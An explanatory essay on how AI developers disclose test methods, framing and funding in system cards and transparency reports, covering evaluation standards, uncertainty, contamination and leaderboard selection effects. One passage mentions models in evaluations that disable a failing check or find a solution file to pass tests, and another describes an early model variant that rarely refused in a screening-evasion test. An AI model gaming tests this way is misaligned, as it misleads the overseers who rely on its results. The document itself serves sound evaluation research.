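# Disclosure of methods, framing and funding in AI developers' transparency reports

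## What AI transparency reports are and who relies on them

An AI transparency report is a document in which an AI developer tells the public how it built, tested or released a model, or how people use it. The best-known kind is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to give test results and describe the safety measures around it. Some developers call it a model card. These documents have grown long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, runs to more than 200 pages. (Fable and Mythos are the same model; Mythos has looser safeguards and goes only to vetted users.)

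One of the report's findings is that Mythos 5.1 "matches the top US labor-market performers" at predicting and designing the behaviour of RNA sequences. To judge that claim, a reader would need to know how Anthropic tested the model, why it chose this question over others, who ran and graded the test, and who paid them.

Anthropic gives a lot of detail about how it ran the test. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences, each with a score from a laboratory measurement. The test-taker isn't told what was measured, and has to predict the scores of further sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno had given the task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, telling them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, one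 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and eight attempts. Anthropic set two thresholds: an average above the 75th percentile of the human scores, and an average above the best human score. It reports that the model passed the lower threshold on both prediction and design. On prediction, the model also passed the 90th percentile, and one of the eight runs beat the best human. "Matches the top performers" therefore describes the best run fairly but slightly overstates the average, which readers can tell only because Anthropic published the percentiles.

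Anthropic says it ran the test because skill in designing sequences contributes to many routes to a biological weapon, such as enhancing a pathogen or devising a new toxin. It calls the test an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient". This is a matter of framing, the choices that define a report's question: which harms count, for whom, compared with what, and who must prove what. One such choice was to compare the model with job candidates who had an afternoon. Comparing it with a specialist team that had a month would have tested something different.

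Anthropic ran the model itself and sent the outputs to Dyno, which graded them against the rubric it uses for human candidates. Anthropic calls this a partnership, and its description of the test gives no terms of payment.

### The vocabulary of testing

The RNA task is an evaluation, which is a test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. It measures ability. Other evaluations measure a tendency, such as how often a model asserts things it knows to be false, or attack the filters around a model to see whether they can be bypassed.

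In a first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model, as Anthropic did for most of the results in the September card. In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation tests the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. During testing, it found that an early variant, running without the separate filters that screen biology requests, rarely refused to help in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout.

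Many evaluations fall between the two. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. But it based its assessment primarily on other evidence, much of it from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

Elicitation is a tester's effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. In a variant of the RNA task, Anthropic gave each model eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts, 24 hours of tool use and two million tokens. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. A low score can therefore be due to a weak model or to too little effort by the tester.

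A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its makers say it does. Anthropic's September card includes a test, developed by SecureBio, in which a model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a virus while evading gene-synthesis companies' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Anthropic questions what this result means because the automatic grading can pass designs that would never yield a working virus and can reject some valid approaches. The company plans to retire the test.

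A threat model specifies who could cause a harm, by what steps, and with what help from the model. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who use the model to make and deploy a known kind of weapon. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team that develops a novel weapon, using the model in place of one of a handful of world-leading specialists. The RNA task belongs to CB-2. An excellent score on textbook virology would matter a great deal for CB-1 but rather little for CB-2.

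A conflict of interest is a tie of money, employment, ownership or access that could bias an evaluator's judgement or appear to. A grader who hopes for another contract from the developer has one, even if every grade is correct. TAIRC's *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like* argues that a report should name its authors, its reviewers' roles, any conflicts of interest and who performed each evaluation. With these facts, readers know the conditions under which a finding was produced, though not whether it is right. Even simple credits can be missed in a long report. Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after releasing it in June, to note that CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, had contributed to one of the virology tests.

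### Kinds of report and their readers

System cards differ in layout but cover similar ground. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has chapters on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions), health advice, hallucinations, alignment and how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. It also has separate parts for tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is both a website and a PDF, and has a change log.

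A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic publishes one on its own schedule, covering all its models and explaining how their abilities, the threat models and the protections fit together. The August 2026 edition describes the company's models as of 15 July. The September card covers only what the new model changes, so its discussion of misalignment consists largely of amendments to numbered claims in the August report. Someone who reads only the card therefore sees only part of the argument. The public version of the risk report is also incomplete, because Anthropic redacted many of its measures of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

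Both documents are based on a safety framework, the developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under that framework, and OpenAI strengthened its protections in response.

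Developers also publish usage reports, which give figures on what people do with a model and how often they break the developer's rules. Their environmental reports estimate the electricity and water a model uses and the emissions it causes.

Readers use transparency reports for different purposes. Regulators check them for compliance, and Anthropic names a Californian law and the EU's code of practice among the regimes it reports under. A public administrator considering a system needs to know whether the tests resemble the intended use, while a researcher needs enough detail to repeat the tests. Journalists often want the rating. The day after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2, EconoTimes published *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), a story based on a single classification in the system card.

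Developers also have to write with courts in mind. Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues (2024) argue in *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* that documentation clarifies who is responsible for which of a system's behaviours, and so helps people harmed by the system seek legal recourse. Mowshowitz (2026), who has read many system cards for his newsletter, remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that much of their content has to be there "in case something goes wrong".

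For some models, outsiders have little to rely on besides the developer's own report. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that independent benchmarkers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. They could score only a related model, Fable 5, and had to decide whether to count the answers an older model gave when Fable's safeguards were triggered.

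Outsiders scrutinize a transparency report when they examine its claims and the evidence for them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) scrutinized Anthropic's November 2026 card. He quoted its finding that 13 of 16 participants in a biology exercise thought the task would be impossible without the model in the 16 hours allowed, and asked what higher number would have crossed the company's threshold. He agreed that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but rejected Anthropic's decision that it also fell short of the threshold for automated research, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9.

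Contestation means that outsiders dispute a claim or decision through a channel that obliges the developer to answer or change course. For example, a user can contest a blocked account through an appeals procedure that guarantees a ruling. A newsletter is not such a channel, because it doesn't oblige anyone at Anthropic to reply.

### From datasheets to transparency reports

AI documentation began with datasets and trained models. Its inventors borrowed from industries such as electronics and food manufacturing, where standard product information is routine. *Datasheets for Datasets* proposed the datasheet, which records how a dataset was collected and processed and what it is suitable for. In 2019 Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document on a trained model. It was to list the intended and unsuitable uses, the metrics and test data, the results under different conditions,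 and ethical considerations and caveats. They warned that a card is only as good as the integrity of the people who write it, and wanted independent audits as well. Model cards spread, but many were incomplete. A 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, found that the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were especially likely to be missing. System cards later covered the whole product, including the software around the model.

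The phrase "transparency report" comes from outside AI. In 2010 Google began publishing the number of requests it received from governments to remove content or hand over information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, trace what followed. Six companies published such reports in 2012. The practice spread quickly after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, and by 2021 the number of companies had reached 88. Campaign groups encouraged it by ranking companies on their openness. Voluntary reporting then declined steeply, and X stopped updating its transparency page.

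Platforms chose what to measure in their reports and how, and they rarely gave outsiders enough access to check the figures, which led critics to dismiss the reports as marketing. Firmer rules produced more informative figures. In its first report under the EU's Digital Services Act, X had to state how many moderation staff it had for each language. It listed more than 2,000 people for English and at most two each for Polish, Dutch, Italian and several others.

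Bommasani and his co-authors, at Stanford, MIT and Princeton, wanted developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) to adopt regular reporting before scandals forced it on them. They drew six design principles from the social media record. The better platforms already followed three of them:

- *Centralisation*: the information is in one predictable place.
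- *Structure*: the report follows set questions, so that readers know what they will find in it.
- *Contextualisation*: the report explains what a non-specialist needs in order to interpret it, such as what counts as a "user".

Platforms generally failed on the other three:

- *Independent specification*: somebody other than the company decides what goes in, because a company left to choose can report only what flatters it.
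- *Standardisation*: every company reports the same items in the same form.
- *Methodology*: the company states how it arrived at each figure.

The proposed reports would use the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by many of the same researchers. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, its properties and test results, and its use and effects. Under the proposal, a developer that will not disclose an item should still include its heading and, where possible, give the reason, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-4's size and training data.

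### What the methodology principle asks for

The methodology principle exists because the same label can refer to different calculations. If two platforms count users but only one merges duplicate accounts, their totals will differ, and a reader who sees only the totals will draw the wrong conclusion. Stating the method prevents this misreading but does not guarantee that the figure is correct. Bernard (2024) points out in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* that outsiders will rarely be able to verify what AI developers report unless governments require access or audits.

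Bommasani and colleagues work through three cases, the first being the carbon footprint of BLOOM, an openly developed language model. They hold up the estimate by Luccioni and colleagues as an example to follow. Its emissions total is a sum,

total = infrastructure + idle + dynamic consumption,

where dynamic consumption is the electricity that the machines draw while computing, idle consumption is what they draw while switched on and waiting, and infrastructure covers the surrounding facility. Other accounts had left some of these components out, which makes a model look cleaner at no cost. Luccioni and colleagues also state which stages they include (making the equipment, training the model, running it), how they convert other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide, and where they got their figure for the carbon intensity of French electricity.

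The number of rule violations by users that a developer detects is easy to report but also easy to misread, since it falls both when users behave better and when detection gets worse. Developers can address this by having people review a random sample, as social media companies already do. In a hypothetical month, a model handles a million conversations and the filters flag 500 of them. Reviewers read 10,000 conversations drawn at random and find 20 violations, a rate of 0.2 per cent. The true total is then about 2,000, and if everything the filters flag is a real violation, they catch roughly a quarter of it. A report that gave only the 500 would leave out about 1,500 violations.

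The remaining case concerns scores on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Google published its Gemini model's MMLU result in direct comparison with GPT-4's, although the two models were tested differently. Gemini used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. GPT-4 was given five sample questions with answers and then answered directly, so some of the gap between the scores may come from the prompting. Fourrier and colleagues found that even different software implementations of MMLU gave the same models noticeably different scores, and sometimes changed which model scored higher. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues ask developers to report how much prompting or extra training went into a score, along with the exact prompts and the code.

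## Disclosing how tests were run and which results were left out

Prompts and code are only part of a test's method. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, in six groups, that developers should meet when reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM stands for A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports. The team consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and several of its own members work for organisations that run such tests.

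| Group | Criteria | What the developer must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat model the test concerns; which scores would be strong evidence for or against the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of the questions; who wrote and checked the answer key; who or what graded, and how well graders agreed |
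| Elicitation | 3 | Exact model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and other efforts to get the best performance |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human test-takers were, how they scored and under what conditions; or why there were none, and what replaces them |
| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions about risk; what results would have changed them; expected progress; time for review before release; disagreements |

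Some criteria apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones, so no single test has to meet all 28. For each criterion, a developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum requirement, a full point for also meeting all or most of the rest, and otherwise nothing. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that a benchmark's inventors published in their own paper unless the report repeats them.

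McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. The grade covers only the reporting, so a useless test could get full marks if the developer described it perfectly.

Government bodies have since addressed many of the same issues. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, opened a draft called AI 800-2 for comment in January 2026. The draft's section on reporting advises evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. CAISI, the NIST centre behind the draft, also offers a template for evaluation reports.

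*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The Network links the AI institutes of nine countries and the EU, and wrote the guidance for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests. A companion piece, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from Canada's AI Safety Institute and ISED, the country's industry department. The institute asks evaluators of every kind to state a test's purpose, method, model settings and limits, along with any conflicts of interest.

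These documents differ most on what comes before and after a test. STREAM has five criteria on what the developer concluded from the results, whereas the Network puts interpretation outside its scope. None of STREAM's criteria covers whether the model saw the questions in training, which both the Network and ISED treat as a serious risk. STREAM also includes a marking scheme, while ISED warns that overly rigid formats may encourage developers to game them.

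None of this yet deals fully with uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. McCaslin and colleagues give only preliminary advice on them. NIST opened a draft on the subject for comment on 24 November (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

### Which model took the test, and with what help

Developers often test several versions of a model and release a later one. If the report doesn't name the tested version, readers will attribute the score to a model that wasn't tested. STREAM requires the developer to state whether the tested version is identical to the released one and, if it isn't, to estimate how much the two versions' abilities differ. The Network also wants evaluators to record which provider's servers ran the model, because some providers compress it or accept only shorter inputs, which can change how it performs.

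When safeguards make a model refuse test questions, the refusals can be mistaken for failures. Suppose a model refuses 40 questions out of 100 and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 45%, but if the refused questions are no harder than the rest, someone who got round the refusals could expect about 75%. A report that didn't mention the refusals would understate the model's ability.

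McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to list the safeguards active in each test, describe any attempts to get past them, and report the extent of refusals if they affected the result. Ideally, developers would test with and without safeguards. Unexpectedly, the version with safeguards scored higher in two of OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, perhaps because training a model not to refuse can damage its other abilities.

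Changing the format of a test's questions can make scores incomparable. OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended answers to make it harder and more realistic. The change is sensible, but a reader who didn't know about it might compare the result with published multiple-choice scores, which include some lucky guesses.

Reports that don't say which tools a model had during a test tend to make it look more capable than it is. A model with web access may find the answers online. The Network also warns of models that disable a failing check or find a solution file left in the test environment. A reader who sees only the score would wrongly assume that such a model had used the skill being tested.

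Too little elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and others, which found that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, could raise its scores enough to rival much larger models. They therefore ask developers to disclose the prompts, the limits on time and tokens, the scaffolding (software that lets a model work in several steps) and any extra training, including the data. Stating only that the developer did "custom fine-tuning" is not enough.

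The opposite error arises when evaluators tune their methods on the questions they use for the final score. Someone who tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions and reports the best result will partly be rewarding prompts that happen to suit those questions. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

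- two to five questions for a first look
- 70–80% for trying out prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score

Using some of a benchmark's questions for tuning leaves fewer for the final set, which makes the final score less precise. If the final set has 25 questions and the model gets 21 right, its score is 84%, but the 95% interval runs from about 65% to 94%. With a very large benchmark, evaluators can use a smaller share for tuning.

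### How many attempts the model had, and who graded them

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Evaluators call this measure pass@10. The 97% is correct, but a report that gives it without the number of attempts makes an unreliable model look almost perfect.

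The calculation assumes that the model has a 30% chance on every question. Another model might always solve the same 30% of the questions and never the others. Its average would also be 30%, but its pass@10 would be no higher. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, argues that this difference matters in practice, drawing on more than 500 test runs with 14 models. A company can't plan for random failures the way it can work around failures that always affect the same tasks. The researchers ran each task five times, and they want evaluators to report how much the results vary for each task. They also advise against presenting a single run as evidence of a reliable ability.

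Whether the average or the best score is more informative depends on the use. The average suits a company that needs a correct answer the first time. For weapons-related tests, McCaslin and colleagues expect the best score to be informative also, because one dangerous answer could be enough. But it is enough only if the user can recognise it. Ten attempts at a computer program are useful to someone who can run and check each one, but ten laboratory protocols, seven of them wrong, are much less useful to a novice who can't tell which are right.

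Grading also introduces errors. Suppose an automated grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. A model that solves 5% of the tasks will appear to solve about 14%, nearly three times as many, while one that solves 80% will appear to solve 78%.

Evaluators now commonly use language models as graders, and some of these models give higher grades to answers from their own model family. STREAM requires the developer to name the grading model, describe its instructions and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts. The Network tells evaluators to make this comparison on a representative sample.

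When a test uses human graders, readers need to know how many there were, what qualified them and whether they knew which answers came from a model. Readers also need a measure of how much the graders agreed, such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Low agreement may mean that the instructions were ambiguous or that experts in the field disagree. In either case, the score depends partly on who did the grading.

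Another problem is errors in the answer key, which the Princeton researchers found in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. An agent that was confident and right looked overconfident if the key was wrong. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents looked better at predicting their own success.

### Human comparisons and questions the model has seen

A claim that a model performs "above expert level" means little unless the developer describes the experts. A microbiologist may do well on questions about growing bacteria and badly on questions about aerosols. STREAM requires developers to report the number of test-takers, their qualifications, their time limit and the resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also explain how they recruited and motivated the test-takers, and report how long they spent on a typical question.

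People who have too little time or no reason to try will score badly, which makes the model look better by comparison. In a weapons test, this overstates the model's danger and can count against the developer. Human test-takers may also get a shortened test or only the questions in their own field, so their scores and the model's don't measure quite the same thing.

A human comparison is sometimes impossible, for example if the task would involve making a prohibited substance. The developer then has to explain this and offer another point of reference, often an earlier model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that, compared this way, each model may look only slightly more capable than the last even as the absolute level of capability becomes dangerous.

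If a model was trained on the test questions, it may be recalling the answers, and its score will be a poor guide to how it handles new questions. Researchers call this contamination. Benchmark makers sometimes put a unique marker, called a canary string, in their files so that others can detect whether a model was trained on them. But ISED points out that it is hard to keep any public material out of training data, and that developers can also generate new questions modelled on the published ones.

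Training a model on material similar to a test can greatly raise its score on that test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on mixtures with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, which is based on the same kind of conversation. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, while the one trained on a mixture with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The Arena data did little to improve performance on other tasks.

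LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an automated judge, whereas real users vote on Arena itself. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a developer can train for a style of test without copying its questions, but weak evidence of how much that training raises scores on the live website.

ISED wants evaluators to disclose how old their questions are and whether the questions are public. Readers can then at least check whether the questions are older than the model's training data.

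### Uncertainty, and the rule that turns a score into a decision

Even with an honest and careful method, a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 questions out of 100 correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of scores one would expect with different but similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. One can reproduce these limits with a standard formula, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson:

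(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the score (0.83), n is the number of questions (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A rival that scores 87 has an interval of about 79% to 92%. The two ranges overlap so much that the rival need not be better.

Checking for overlap is crude, though, because it treats the models as if they had taken different tests, when they usually answer the same questions. A paired comparison is more precise because it uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

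A result of 87 against 83 is inconclusive even in the case most favourable to the higher-scoring model, where it solved every question the other model did and four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and all four would favour the same one one time in eight.

With scores of 91 and 83, the intervals still overlap, but the result may be conclusive. If the better model solved every question the other solved, plus eight more, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If instead it solved 14 questions the other missed and missed six the other solved, the figure would be about 12%. Because the overall scores are the same either way, readers can distinguish these cases only if the developer publishes results for each question, as NIST's draft suggests evaluators consider doing.

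Repeating a test reduces the effect of the model's randomness, but only more questions can reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Ten runs of the same 100 questions could therefore yield a misleadingly narrow interval around the score. In a study of 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST researchers used statistical models to separate these sources of variation and estimate how hard each question was.

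Finally, the developer should disclose what it would have done if the score had been different. STREAM requires the developer to state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it chose those scores before the test. A model's failure on an easy test is more reassuring than its failure on a very hard one.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which novices score 60%. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skill, because answering the questions is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A higher score is only a minor sign of danger and a reason to test further.

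A developer that hasn't committed to a rule can move the threshold after seeing the result. Mowshowitz points to this problem when he asks what number above 13 out of 16 would have crossed Anthropic's threshold. McCaslin and colleagues also want to know how much time the safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone on the team disagreed.

### Choosing the best of many variants

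A developer can describe a test accurately and still mislead readers by leaving out the other tests it ran. Suppose it tests 27 equally good variants of a model once each, and the scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value. The expected error is about 6 points with two variants, 15 with ten and 22 with fifty. Readers can't detect this error from the top variant's result alone, so they need to know about the other variants tested.

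The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into a score for each model. On the site's Elo-style scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. This is a small difference in quality, but it can move a model several places in the ranking.

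Singh and colleagues analysed about two million of these contests from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected 5,800 random contests from the first three months of 2025. They found 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, shortly before the company released Llama 4. Another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. Providers could withdraw a variant and keep its score private.

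One of the paper's two attempts to measure the advantage was a simulation that drew scores for imaginary variants and recorded the highest. The paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, which determined the size of the gain. LMArena put the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

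For the other measurement, the authors submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena answered that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is right, but it doesn't refute the criticism, because a provider can exploit noise by testing repeatedly and publishing only its best score. The intervals extend about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of 10 or 11 points if they are 95% intervals. With that much noise, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain a little over 20 points. LMArena's lower estimate of the gain implies noise of about 5 points, which is plausible if each variant collects more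 votes. The two sides therefore disagree more about how many votes a private variant receives than about the mechanism.

They also disagree about whether private testing is bad. LMArena says that private testing helps providers find the model people like best, and that a good benchmark should do this. Some of the 27 variants were probably better than others, so part of the winner's lead was probably real. LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues believe that only some providers knew they could test several variants.

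The critics have an interest too. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They disclose both facts in the paper. LMArena adds that Cohere tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI did.

Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place in early April 2025, which puzzled users because it didn't seem that good to them. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the reason may be that Meta had submitted a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which users did not have. More votes could not have corrected this, because they would only have made the submitted version's score more precise.

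The operators, now called Arena, have since changed several rules. They first planned to mark a score as provisional if the provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep that mark until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, covers every model tested anonymously before release but no longer specifies a number of votes.

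If a model goes on the leaderboard before its public release, the provider must now confirm in writing that the leaderboard and public versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The April policy also allowed providers to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's answers. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer mentions this option.

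Fresh votes are a good remedy because they are not used to choose the winner. But if Arena keeps the earlier votes in the total, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 2,000 old ones will only halve the error. Providers may still test several variants and withdraw them, and only they receive the private results.

### Publishing every result, registering tests and holding questions back

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to permanently publish every variant's score and to limit each provider to a fixed number of private tests, for example three at a time. If readers could see all 27 scores, they could judge how much of the winner's lead was luck. The operator of a shared platform can enforce such rules because it sees every submission.

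Outsiders cannot count the tests a company runs internally. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report results under major alternative conditions, such as with other tools or safeguards, or to state that they ran no such tests. Readers still have to take the developer's word for it. An easier remedy is for developers to choose the best variant using one set of questions and report its score on another. This removes the bias from selecting the highest score, even if the other variants' scores stay private.

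Another approach is to register a test in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. The Network describes this as agreeing on the experiments and the draft report before the evaluator starts work with the model. Under STREAM, a developer says whether it published its plan for interpreting the results beforehand or shared it with a credible third party. In one of STREAM's fictional examples, a company gives the British and American institutes a list of five warning signs and promises to raise the model's risk level if any three appear.

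Registering tests in advance makes it harder for a developer to move a threshold, switch to a more favorable statistic or drop an unfavorable test without anyone noticing. The developer may still change its interpretation later, as long as it discloses the change. But registration doesn't stop a developer from running private trials until it knows how the registered test will turn out, and it doesn't fix a badly chosen test.

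To guard against contamination, tests need questions that developers haven't seen. ISED suggests that impartial bodies keep a large part of each test secret. If a model does much better on the public questions than on comparable secret ones, it has probably trained on the public ones. NIST has begun a similar programme. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), organisations supply data that is not in any model's training set, NIST tests models on it, and the results are public.

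Test questions may stop being secret after their first use. Singh and colleagues note that companies running models for Arena on their own servers can collect every prompt those models receive. Developers can collect secret test questions in the same way, unless a contract or technical barrier prevents it. It also matters who owns the questions, as became clear with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded.

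### What evaluators may withhold

ISED accepts three kinds of secrecy. Evaluators should hold back hazardous material, such as questions and answers about making weapons, and they should not publish attack methods that would help people misuse a model. They may also keep test questions private to keep them out of training data. In each case they should still disclose whatever they safely can. For a hazardous dataset, this includes how they made and checked it, general information about its contents, and perhaps some invented examples.

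McCaslin and colleagues give an example of a partly redacted question. It hides the pathogen and the genetic change, but readers can still see the length of the answer, the question's difficulty ranking and the need for detailed laboratory procedures. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers keep proprietary methods private. Commercial secrecy is not on ISED's list, and it is a weaker reason for withholding information because it protects the company rather than the public or the test.

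Developers can disclose most details of their methods without helping an attacker. Even when they can't publish any of the test questions, they can report the model version, the number of attempts, the agreement between graders and the confidence interval.

For the rest, ISED proposes different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get enough to understand a result. Governments, designated evaluation networks and independent oversight bodies could see more sensitive material under suitable controls. The model's developer may need everything, including the exact weaknesses, to fix them.

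Under this arrangement, the public depends on the readers with more access. STREAM therefore lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail only if the developer has shared it with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in its report. The statement should specify what the party saw and whether it found the material convincing, because confirmation that it received a file would give readers little new information.

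## Disclosing how the problem was defined

Two developers can run the same test and report it in full, yet reach opposite conclusions because they asked different questions. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with no help, 30% with a search engine, 34% with an older AI model and 36% with a new one. The new model more than triples the success rate compared with no help, raises it by a fifth compared with a search engine, and barely raises it compared with the older model. The first comparison exaggerates the danger if everyone has a search engine, while the last one obscures it if the older model is already too dangerous.

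A report can state and defend six framing choices: the comparison it makes, which harms it covers, its threat model, its unit of measurement, what it does and doesn't count, and who bears the burden of proof.

### Which harms count

A developer that tests thoroughly whether its model could help someone make biological weapons may report nothing about bias or pollution. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much developers disclose on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject, giving 1 point for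 a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context. They also held ten interviews with people who develop models.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Only about 8% of the developers' release reports covered data and moderation labour. The average for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, although the earlier figure covers only four models. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its latest.

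Part of the gap between developers and outsiders comes from how the team gathered its sources. It found outside work by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper with nothing on that subject was unlikely to be included, while developers' reports scored zero for every subject they skipped. The comparison therefore shows only that outsiders go into far more detail when they cover a subject. This difference in selection doesn't affect the decline within developers' own reports.

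The choice of seven subjects also frames the problem. Reuel and colleagues left out joint tests with bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because those tests concern other risks, such as biosecurity. A developer with a low score may therefore have published a lot about weapons. Like STREAM's grades, the scores cover only the reporting, not the quality of the tests.

One interviewee from a company said bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Toxic output gets more attention because companies already treat it as a risk to their reputation. One interviewee said evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

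Others described practical obstacles, such as too few staff and no good tests. Some companies that rent out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes it hard to estimate emissions. Reuel and colleagues accept that there are no reliable methods for assessing privacy and labour, but they reject this excuse for environmental impacts, because developers used to report them.

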